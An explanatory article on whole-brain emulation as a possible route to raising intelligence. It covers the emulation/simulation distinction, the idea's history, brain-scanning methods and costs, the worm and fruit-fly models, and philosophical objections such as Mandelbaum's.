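# Whole-brain emulation as a route to cognitive enhancement: feasibility, failed trials and the case for caution

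## What whole-brain emulation is, and how it became a proposal for raising intelligence

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a mind into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. A running instance of the model is called an emulation, and the person who supplies the brain is its donor. "Uploading" is the term for the process in science fiction and much of the older literature, and the economist Robin Hanson shortens "emulation" to "em".

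Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. Complete wiring maps showing every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Interest in the idea still extends well beyond neuroscience, because an operator could run an emulation faster than a living brain, make many copies of it, or alter it and keep the changes that help. Some futurists therefore count emulation among the possible ways to raise intelligence.

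### Emulation and simulation

A simulation only has to match outward behaviour, while an emulation also has to match the internal chain of causes that produces it. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate simulation with a large language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the author's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far less information than a brain. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory from its stored trace or report that there is none.

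Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the distinction a mathematical form. Suppose that a system has a state x at time t, receives inputs I and produces outputs O, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, and g is the rule that turns states into behaviour. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. The diary model reproduces some of the outputs, but its F is largely unrelated to f.

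Taken literally, this standard is too strict. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow over time, so even a flawless rule would not reproduce the donor's next week exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation then does something that the donor might well have done. Testers therefore have to judge whether it behaves in character, because they cannot expect its actions to match the donor's one by one. That judgment is less exact and easier to dispute.

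Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish degrees of success. An emulation might behave and learn like a human being without resembling anyone in particular, or it might resemble its donor more than anyone else and keep most of the donor's memories and skills. They list three harder achievements: filling a social role such as a job, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the donor. The degree of success needed for enhancement depends on who is meant to benefit. A society that wants more intellectual work done needs an emulation that can do the job, whereas a donor who hopes to become cleverer needs the emulation to be the same person. Even sympathetic philosophers are unsure whether it would be. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, leans towards thinking that a person could survive the process, but he would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain.

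### The route from brain to altered mind

The scan would probably destroy the brain, at least in early versions. Technicians would first preserve the brain, either with chemical fixatives or by vitrification, which cools tissue into a glass-like solid. They would then cut it into very thin slices and image each one under a microscope. Software would align the images and trace every neuron through the stack to reconstruct the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses.

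Like a circuit diagram, a connectome does nothing on its own. To turn it into a working emulation, researchers have to find the rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time, a stage called functionalisation. A computer can then run the emulation with a simulated body and surroundings. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, warned that an emulation without any connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought that quite crude eyes, ears and fingers might be enough to make its life worth living. Researchers can speed up, copy or modify the emulation only once it runs stably. Modifying it means deliberately changing the structure or rules of the emulated brain.

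The steps leading up to a running emulation do not require anyone to understand how a brain thinks. Hanson compared the process to porting software, or moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, provided they know the language it was written in. Sandberg and Bostrom adopted the same idea as a working hypothesis: builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, and intelligence should emerge from these whether or not anyone can explain it. They added that some understanding of brain function is necessary to decide which data matter and to tell whether the result is working. Still, the approach appeals to anyone who believes that designing a mind from scratch is harder than copying one.

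### What the route takes for granted

The route rests on three assumptions, and objections to emulation usually attack one of them.

One assumption is that the mind depends on brain processes. If something beyond the brain's physical workings steered thought, a copy of those workings would leave it out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends the assumption by treating the brain, like any other organ, as a system of parts that interact according to laws. He thinks the evidence favours this view but does not regard the matter as settled.

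Whether the copy would also have experiences is a separate question, and those who think it would usually appeal to functionalism. Functionalism defines a mental state, such as a pain or a belief, by what causes it and what it causes, which implies that a computer that reproduces the causal organisation of a brain reproduces the mind too, whatever the computer is made of. Biological theories of consciousness hold instead that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers broadly sides with the functionalists, arguing that nobody can point to a principled difference between neurons and silicon that would explain why only neurons give rise to experience. Much of the engineering case still holds even if he is wrong, since Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation that merely behaves and works as a person does requires no strong metaphysical assumption. Whether functionalism is true therefore matters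 more to the donor than it would to an employer.

Emulation also requires that what brains do can be computed, or at least that any part that can't be computed makes no difference to behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus have all argued that human thought can do more than any ordinary program. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary program, because if neurons exploit some exotic quantum process, engineers could build devices that exploit it too. This is a fair defence of artificial minds in general, but it does less for emulation, because the usual plan is to load a scan into a conventional computer, and that plan would fail if Penrose is right. Even if a computer could emulate a brain in principle, an affordable one might not be able to in practice, and Sandberg and Bostrom list this practical question as a separate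 assumption.

The remaining assumption is that an emulation needs only a manageable level of detail. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following every atom, because the large-scale behaviour hardly depends on the small-scale details. This shortcut does not work for turbulent fluids. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence from small-scale details scale separation, and they concede that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked it. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap, most participants placed the necessary detail somewhere between networks of individually firing neurons and models that also track electrical currents and chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two thought that early emulations might have to include the states and locations of protein complexes.

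Eighteen years later that question is still open. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, signalling peptides and direct electrical junctions between neurons among the features that might matter, and they argue that only a cycle of modelling and experiment can decide. This looks like the most vulnerable of the three assumptions. It would fail if some detail too small or too numerous to record affects how people think, even if no one's philosophy of mind is overturned.

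### How emulation became an enhancement proposal

The idea predates the digital computer. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brains cell by cell with synthetic parts, and from the 1950s novelists wrote about stored and transferable minds. Sandberg and Bostrom credit a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis of the engineering. Merkle predicted that the wiring of a structure as large as the human brain could be fully analysed within a few decades.

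By then Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had given the proposal its popular form in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and enhancement was his reason for making it. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) worried that people would soon be unable to follow the discoveries of their own machines. Genetic engineering would still leave them with slow neurons, and a robot body with "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". So he imagined a robot surgeon who models the outermost layer of a conscious patient's brain and lets the patient switch between tissue and model to check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process with each deeper layer until the skull is empty.

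Next the patient turns a dial and thinks a thousand times faster. Moravec saw that this might not be enough, since a mind with a thousand times as long to think might get bored. His patient therefore edits the program to delay boredom, then enlarges short-term memory to hold longer trains of thought, and finally long-term memory, because a month now feels like a century. Moravec presents these modifications as adjustments that an owner makes to a program, but he does not explain how the owner would find the right settings or what the wrong ones would do.

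Hanson's 1994 article was more cautious. He asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design human-level artificial intelligence, and he expected the main effects to come from speed and copying. A lawyer willing to work for low pay could fill a whole profession with copies of herself, which would lower wages. He expected little from altering minds. He thought people who understood the brain only at the level of its smallest parts would keep much the same sorts of motives and abilities. Moravec and Hanson in effect disagree about whether being able to copy a brain also means being able to improve one, and later writers have not settled the question.

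In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom turned the scenario into a research programme with milestones, running from worms and insects through mice to humans. They showed little interest in enhancement, noting in one line of a list of reasons for studying emulation that it "may represent a radical new form of human enhancement". Two years later, Chalmers brought the idea to academic philosophers, mainly as evidence that human-level artificial intelligence is possible.

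Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then placed emulation among the routes to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide to the book, lists the others as artificial intelligence, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article published in The Conversation the same year, Bostrom wrote that emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He thought a cruder version would probably arrive before a faithful one and produce a distorted, only roughly human mind. He expected the research to contribute even sooner to neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular brain. He did not recommend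 emulation, and preferred that people improve their own biology first.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) compared emulation more directly with gene editing, brain implants, transplanted neurons and several other methods. He judged them all against the goal of producing many people with abilities seven standard deviations above the average, a level so rare that nobody now alive would be expected to reach it. He set this goal because he believed that people as they are cannot work out how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. He favoured changing the genome before birth and regarded emulation as harder and riskier than the alternatives.

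### Why a perfect copy is only as clever as its donor

None of this history shows that emulating a brain makes anyone more intelligent. Chalmers explains the difficulty with the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligence. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, since its designers can refine it or train it for longer. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as he remarks, getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Emulation has the same limitation. A crude emulation may improve as its makers correct their errors, but the corrections bring it closer to the donor. Once it matches the donor, so that F equals f in the notation above, there is nothing left to correct.

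Any gain therefore has to come from something added afterwards. Faster hardware and large groups of copies might accomplish a great deal, and Chalmers allows that they could hasten the arrival of minds beyond the human level. But he treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that only runs faster is not more intelligent. On this usage, modification is the only one of the three operations that changes the mind's own abilities, and it requires the knowledge that the earlier stages did without. A programmer can port a program to a new machine without understanding it, but has to learn something about how it works to improve it. Benson-Tilsen accordingly classes emulation with the methods that people must "figure out", in contrast to genetic methods, which can draw on natural differences among billions of living people.

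Software would make it easier in some respects to work out how to modify an emulation, because experimenters could inspect every part of it, repeat a computation exactly, and run altered and unaltered copies side by side. But modification would also remove the standard they had used to judge the copy, which was that any departure from the donor's character counted as an error. An improved emulation is meant to differ from the donor in some ways, so experimenters could no longer use the donor's behaviour to tell which differences were damage.

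## Scanning a human brain

To emulate a particular person, technicians would have to record how that person's neurons connect, and enough about each connection to work out its effect. Zanichelli and colleagues give the human brain about 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is less certain, with estimates for the whole brain ranging from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A common working figure is 170 trillion, but the best count for the neocortex alone (the brain's folded outer layer) is already 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent.

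A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side, although *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) allows a few tens of nanometres. At 10 nanometres, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres fills 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. Compression might shrink them about a hundredfold. If 100 bits were enough to describe a synapse, a wiring diagram of the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take up about 2 petabytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the raw images.

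Wiring alone does not determine what a brain does. Two synapses that look the same can release different chemicals or have different receptors, the proteins that detect those chemicals. Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores that let electrical current through the membrane. These molecules help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires, so a scan has to identify them or give researchers a way to infer them.

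### Electron microscopy

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all the synapse-level maps that exist. Technicians pump fixative through the brain's blood vessels as the animal dies, then remove the brain and cut it into pieces small enough for their equipment. They stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out under an electron beam. They then either cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one, or repeatedly image the face of a block and remove its top layer with a knife or an ion beam. The fastest microscopes split the beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect only 100 to 200 million in continuous use, after allowing for downtime and changes of sample.

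Software then aligns the images, and neural networks identify which voxels belong to the same cell. The networks can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. Even rare mistakes matter, because an axon one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images. The best recent alignment software leaves about 0.06 per cent of image pairs misaligned, which would mean about 30 bad joins along that axon. People therefore have to proofread the traced shapes against the images. For a pyramidal neuron in the mouse cortex, one of the hardest types to trace, proofreading the nearby branches of the axon takes about 40 hours.

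The finished map shows the shape of every cell and the position of every synapse, but very little molecular detail. It usually misses the direct electrical junctions between cells, which are about 2 nanometres wide.

### Expansion microscopy

An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish points less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians fix the brain and cut it into sections, typically 50 to 70 micrometres thick, then soak each section in chemicals that form a swellable gel throughout it. They loosen the proteins and add water, and the gel swells evenly in every direction, carrying the proteins with it. A second round of gel swells the tissue further. Dyes that bind to all proteins then show the general structure, antibodies mark particular proteins, and a light microscope images the tissue. If the tissue has swollen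 sixteenfold in each direction, details originally 16 nanometres apart are about 250 nanometres apart.

LICONN, a 2025 version of the method, came close to this figure in mouse cortex, resolving about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth. Its developers traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy teams. They could also tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses and label a protein found in electrical junctions. Another group has imaged more than 20 proteins in one specimen by staining it repeatedly.

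The method has its own weaknesses. Antibodies reveal only the proteins researchers choose to look for, and each further round of staining takes more time. LICONN's resolution in depth is about the width of the thinnest axons, which leaves little margin for error in tracing them. Large pieces of tissue may also swell unevenly. Sixteenfold swelling in each direction increases volume about 4,000 times, so a human brain would become nearly five cubic metres of gel. Technicians would have to match up the edges of every section.

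### Why the donor's brain does not survive

Both methods kill the tissue before imaging starts. Fixative stops the chemistry of living cells, and technicians then cut the brain into pieces, which they stain with metal or expand in gel. The cutting is necessary because electrons penetrate only very thin sections, and stains and gels take too long to soak through thick ones.

Existing methods of imaging a living brain fall far short of the necessary detail. Brain tissue scatters light, which limits cellular-resolution imaging in mice to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and magnetic resonance imaging cannot resolve single neurons. X-rays reach further, and researchers have used them to resolve individual synapses in dead, resin-filled brain tissue without slicing it, but the doses needed for fine detail damage even this preserved tissue. An international consortium plans to X-ray a whole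 human brain at 300 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing synapses. X-rays might one day make slicing unnecessary, but the brain would still have to come from a dead donor.

### The largest maps so far

In 2024 researchers published the first map of every neuron in an adult fruit fly's brain, which came from a female, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The map contains about 140,000 neurons, and simple models built on it already reproduce parts of feeding and grooming. In September 2026 a team from Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The news article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* gives it more than 166,000 neurons, and International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map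 Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports over 300 million connections. Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted it among the finished maps in 2025.

No vertebrate map is as complete. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but people are still proofreading the results. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Software found about 523 million synapses in it, but by January 2025 proofreaders had corrected the axons of only about 1,700 of its roughly 120,000 neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. Google Research treats its share of this work as a test of whether the technology can be scaled to a whole mouse brain.

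The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain. Surgeons removed it from a patient's temporal lobe while treating epilepsy. The images fill 1.4 petabytes. The first release included 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

### From a mouse to a human

In 2023 the charitable foundation Wellcome published a report on what it would take to map a complete mouse connectome. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of Zanichelli's co-authors, summarises its estimates. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate a similar imaging time of about four years for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, using twenty 91-beam machines that each record 200 million voxels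 a second. This is a projection, as nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

Twenty machines running for four years make 80 machine-years. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it at the same rate would take about 192,000 machine-years, or nearly 20,000 machines running for a decade. For expansion microscopy, the same calculation starts from LICONN's demonstrated pace of about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours.

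| Method | Machine-years for a mouse | Machine-years for a human |
|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscopes at 200 million voxels a second | 80 | 192,000 |
| LICONN at its demonstrated speed | about 370 | about 890,000 |
| LICONN's tissue preparation with much faster optics (not yet demonstrated) | about 7 | about 16,000 |

The cost of the electron microscopy scan depends heavily on the cost of buying and maintaining each machine. Zanichelli and colleagues price an advanced instrument at between $0.5 million and $10 million, with about as much again for maintenance over three to five years. If each machine lasts four years, the scan would cost between $50 billion and $1 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, uses a budget threshold of $100 billion for a human connectome, near the bottom of that range.

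Other figures suggest that $100 billion would not be enough with present machines, and that hundreds of billions is more realistic for imaging alone. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging estimate by 2,400 gives $480–720 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues also quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would bring the total to between $1.7 trillion and $8.4 trillion. Their four-year estimate for the mouse assumes that the machines work at the top of their expected range. Elsewhere they extrapolate from a current project and conclude that a mouse would need 40 to 50 machines for about five years, roughly three times as much machine time.

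Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, but only if LICONN's sharp images can be combined with faster optics. ExA-SPIM, a system that costs $175,000 to $250,000, records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate. Sixteen thousand such machines could image a human brain in a year and would cost $3–4 billion, excluding the labour of preparing the tissue, data storage and any extra rounds of staining. But ExA-SPIM achieved its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. Its developers are working on a better lens.

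### How tracing became cheaper

Proofreading accounted for most of Wellcome's cost estimate. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation that develops an alternative to proofreading, estimates that it makes up more than 95 per cent of the cost of a mapping project. Most of the savings since 2023 would therefore have to come from this stage, and two developments make them plausible.

One is better software, such as PATHFINDER, which Google researchers described in 2025. It proposes many ways of joining the traced fragments of neurons and uses a second model to judge which resulting shapes look like real neurons. Its developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli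 and colleagues assume for outsourced work, that would cost $74 million, compared with billions in Wellcome's estimate. A human brain would still take about 18 billion hours, or about nine million working years, so people could do only a small part of the checking.

The other is protein barcoding. E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, where each neuron makes its own combination. After expanding and staining the tissue, technicians can recognise fragments of the same neuron by their shared markers, even across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single-colour stain. Losing a slice would be much less serious, because software could find the same neuron on the other side of the gap.

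Unlike better software, barcoding would require doctors to infect a human donor's brain with engineered viruses some time before death, because only living neurons can make the proteins. Doctors could not barcode an already preserved brain. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells.

Asimov Press now thinks a mouse connectome could be completed in about five years for $100 million, citing expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. That is less than a fiftieth of the lowest total implied by Wellcome's figures. Each advance has worked on small samples, but nobody has yet combined them across a whole mammalian brain. PATHFINDER's results come from a preprint, and other groups have not yet confirmed them on different kinds of images. The estimate is best read as a target for the next few years. At the same cost per unit of volume,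 a human connectome would cost $240 billion.

### Errors that nobody can correct

Scanning destroys the brain, so anything that technicians fail to record is lost. Nobody yet knows which molecules an emulation needs. If technicians label 20 proteins and learn years later that another one affects how synapses change, they cannot go back and measure it in the donor. Practising on animals would reduce this risk, since researchers can scan another mouse when an emulation of the first goes wrong. But a method that works for mice might still miss something that matters only in people.

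Keeping the tissue after a scan lets technicians collect some of the information they missed. In one form of electron microscopy, the sections stay on a wafer or tape, where technicians can stain and image them again, but other forms destroy each layer as the scan proceeds. Expanded tissue can be stained with several rounds of antibodies. Re-examining the tissue cannot recover molecules that the preparation washed out or altered beyond recognition, or show how a neuron behaved while the donor was alive.

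Software might fill some of the gaps. LICONN's developers trained a model to predict the position of certain synaptic proteins from the general structure alone, and it was accurate on tissue outside its training data. For the male fly, International Business Times reports, the team used a generative model to smooth over the seams between blocks of tissue. Such predictions are based on what brain tissue usually looks like. They may be good enough for an emulation that only has to think and work as people generally do. But where a donor's synapses differ from the usual pattern, the software would tend to replace them with more typical ones. Testers would no longer have the original brain to compare with the emulation, and every copy made from the scan would have the same error.

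## Turning a scan into a mind that works and learns

A scan records a brain at a single moment. The next stage, functionalisation, is to find the rules that make up the function f introduced earlier. Researchers have to discover these rules in living neurons, because dead tissue does not fire or learn, and then decide which rules apply to each scanned cell.

The emulation's rules have to cover learning as well as thinking, because the activity that carries a thought through a brain also changes the synapses along its path. Some of these changes fade within a second and others last for life. By contrast, engineers usually train an artificial neural network and fix its connections before putting it to use.

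### From milliseconds to weeks

Firing takes milliseconds and is the process neuroscientists understand best. A neuron adds up the currents arriving at its synapses and fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when its voltage crosses a threshold. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in 1952, and decades of recordings have supported them. The main open question is how much of a neuron's shape to include in the model. A point neuron has one voltage for the whole cell. A compartmental model divides the cell's branches into sections with their own voltages, which can take a hundred times as much computing. Linssen and Koene (2025) note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that modellers can merge compartments with a gradual loss of accuracy but have no established rule for when to stop.

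Use makes a synapse stronger or weaker for a few seconds. For example, a burst of spikes may leave it short of the chemical it releases, so later spikes have less effect until it recovers. Fairly simple equations describe these changes.

Lasting changes in a synapse develop over minutes to hours, and there are serious gaps in what is known about them. One widely used rule strengthens or weakens a synapse according to which of its two neurons fired first, and by how long. Rules like this reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in set patterns, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of ordinary life. Inside the cell, the change depends on enzymes, genes switching on and off, and newly made proteins. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect these processes, but a rule based only on the timing of spikes doesn't account for them.

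Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. This rewiring is the slowest process and the least understood.

The rules that govern slow changes in synapses are hard to learn because researchers have to observe the same synapses before and after they change. The methods that show every synapse kill the tissue, so researchers can observe each sample only once. Neurons in a dish allow repeated measurements, but they may not behave as they would in a brain. Recordings from living animals are also limited. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the broadest recordings last minutes to hours.

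A more direct approach would be to grow many batches of neurons, stimulate them in different ways, and preserve each batch at a set time to examine its molecules. The results would fill in a table showing how each type of neuron responds to each kind of input. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. Researchers might have to pay most of this cost only once, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow.

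The rules vary between people, though, and small differences can matter. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of the COMT gene, which affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine and is associated with better working memory. Drugs such as benzodiazepines make it harder to form new memories without altering the wiring a scan would record. By contrast, some people can still think and speak after losing a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery. An emulation with slightly wrong slow rules might therefore seem normal at first and then drift, like someone on long-term medication that affects mood or memory.

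### Why a frozen emulation would not be enough

Most existing brain models include only the fast rules. A human emulation built this way might react sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not remember a conversation an hour later. Operators could restart it from the same state for each short task, which some employers might find useful. But few people could do difficult intellectual work if they had to start afresh every few minutes.

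This limitation matters more for enhancement, because someone who gains extra neurons or a larger memory has to learn to use them, and a frozen emulation cannot learn. Experimenters also could not find out whether a modification helps the emulation to learn, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, or whether it does harm over time. Anyone who wants to improve an emulation therefore needs the slow rules from the start.

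### The worm: a small brain that nobody has emulated

*C. elegans* is an obvious animal to practise on because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. That map combined several worms, but researchers have since mapped about ten individuals. Even so, no model yet reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

The wiring diagram leaves too much unspecified. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, built a simulated nervous system and body, but its contributors had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate the rest from other species. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often departed from the wiring diagram because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they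 have no synapse with. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry such signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm model that includes them.

BAAIWorm, a worm simulation released in 2024, is one of the most advanced attempts. Scans supplied the shapes of its neurons and the pattern of connections between them. Its developers added 14 types of ion channel and matched five representative neurons to electrical recordings, then set the other neurons' parameters by functional group. An optimisation program adjusted the properties of the synapses, which did not come from a scan, until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The developers also built the body, with its 96 muscles, and a simplified version of the surrounding fluid.

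BAAIWorm, a simulated worm, has 136 neurons and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Removing the neurons' branches or connections disrupts its forward movement, so the scanned structure contributes to how it moves. But the connections stay fixed while the model runs, so it cannot learn to associate a smell with food as a living worm can.

The method used to build the worm model would also be difficult to apply to a human donor. Its developers could tune the model because other researchers had recorded activity in much of the worm's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so builders of a human emulation would have to infer most of its settings from the scan.

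### The fly: how far wiring alone can go

A fruit fly model published the same year tested how much researchers can infer from a scan. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons and added as little to the wiring as they could. The scan provided the connections and the number of synapses in each. Software predicted which signalling chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Every neuron then follows the same two equations:

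dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input from its synapses. Without new input, g fades to zero and v returns to its resting level of −52 millivolts, at rates set by the constants τ and T. When a neuron fires, it makes g jump in each neuron it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them. The jump is upwards if the firing neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts.

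Shiu and colleagues took almost all the constants from earlier research and chose only one freely, the strength of a single synapse. They assumed that no neuron fires until something stimulates it. This model's equations also leave every connection fixed.

The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In every run, stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 runs, which suggests that the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

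The researchers then tested the model's predictions in live flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off. The model had predicted that six types of neuron were necessary for the response to water, and silencing five of them did reduce it. The model also correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons previously thought to attract flies to food would suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was strong. A separate test on grooming involved two groups of antennal neurons that connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and imaging of live flies confirmed this.

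In all, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiment. That figure is flattering, because it includes a test in which the correct answer was usually "no effect". The researchers stimulated 106 types of neuron, and the model correctly predicted whether the proboscis would move for 101 of them. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been correct for 92. Without this test, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

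The model's failures suggest some of what else an emulation needs. It did poorly with inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. It also missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which live flies need for a normal feeding response. When the researchers reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies responded much as they did when Usnea was silenced. Usnea probably works partly through these chemical signals, which the model leaves out.

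In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that this was the first time a complete brain emulation had produced several behaviours in a virtual body. The wiring came from the same scan as before, the body from an existing fly simulation, NeuroMechFly v2, and the physics from a general-purpose program called MuJoCo. The brain map does not include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. Engineers therefore had to link the brain's output to the body's movements, and a viewer cannot tell from a video of the walking fly how much of the walking comes from the scan.

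The launch text, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says the brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the 101 out of 106 in the proboscis test, a much narrower achievement than the wording implies. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth publicly called Eon Systems' video misleading. The company was more careful in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Later versions may need fewer engineered links. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map of how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body.

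### Mandelbaum's case against emulation

Chemical signals are also central to Eric Mandelbaum's philosophical case against emulation in *Everything and More* (2022). He says the proposal is attractive because builders could copy a brain without understanding it. He thinks this works only if a connectome is enough to reproduce a person's psychology, and he doubts that it is. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, without changing a single connection. A copy of the wiring alone might therefore lack the donor's temperament, as in Mandelbaum's example of an energetic person whose copy turns out to be "a sickly sloth".

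Mandelbaum concludes that defenders of emulation must accept one of two unwelcome views. One is that the mind depends on functional details smaller than neurons, so scans would have to record much more detail, perhaps down to individual molecules, and the emulation's builders would have to understand it. The other is a biological theory of consciousness, on which a program would not be conscious at all. He does not claim to know which view is right.

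The support he reports for the biological theory includes an argument by the philosopher Ned Block. In a classic experiment, people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. If a cue afterwards directs them to one row, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve letters, although most never became available to report. He concludes that consciousness cannot simply be a matter of making information available to the rest of the mind. Even if he is right, it does not follow that consciousness requires living cells, because it might depend on an earlier stage of visual processing that software could also reproduce.

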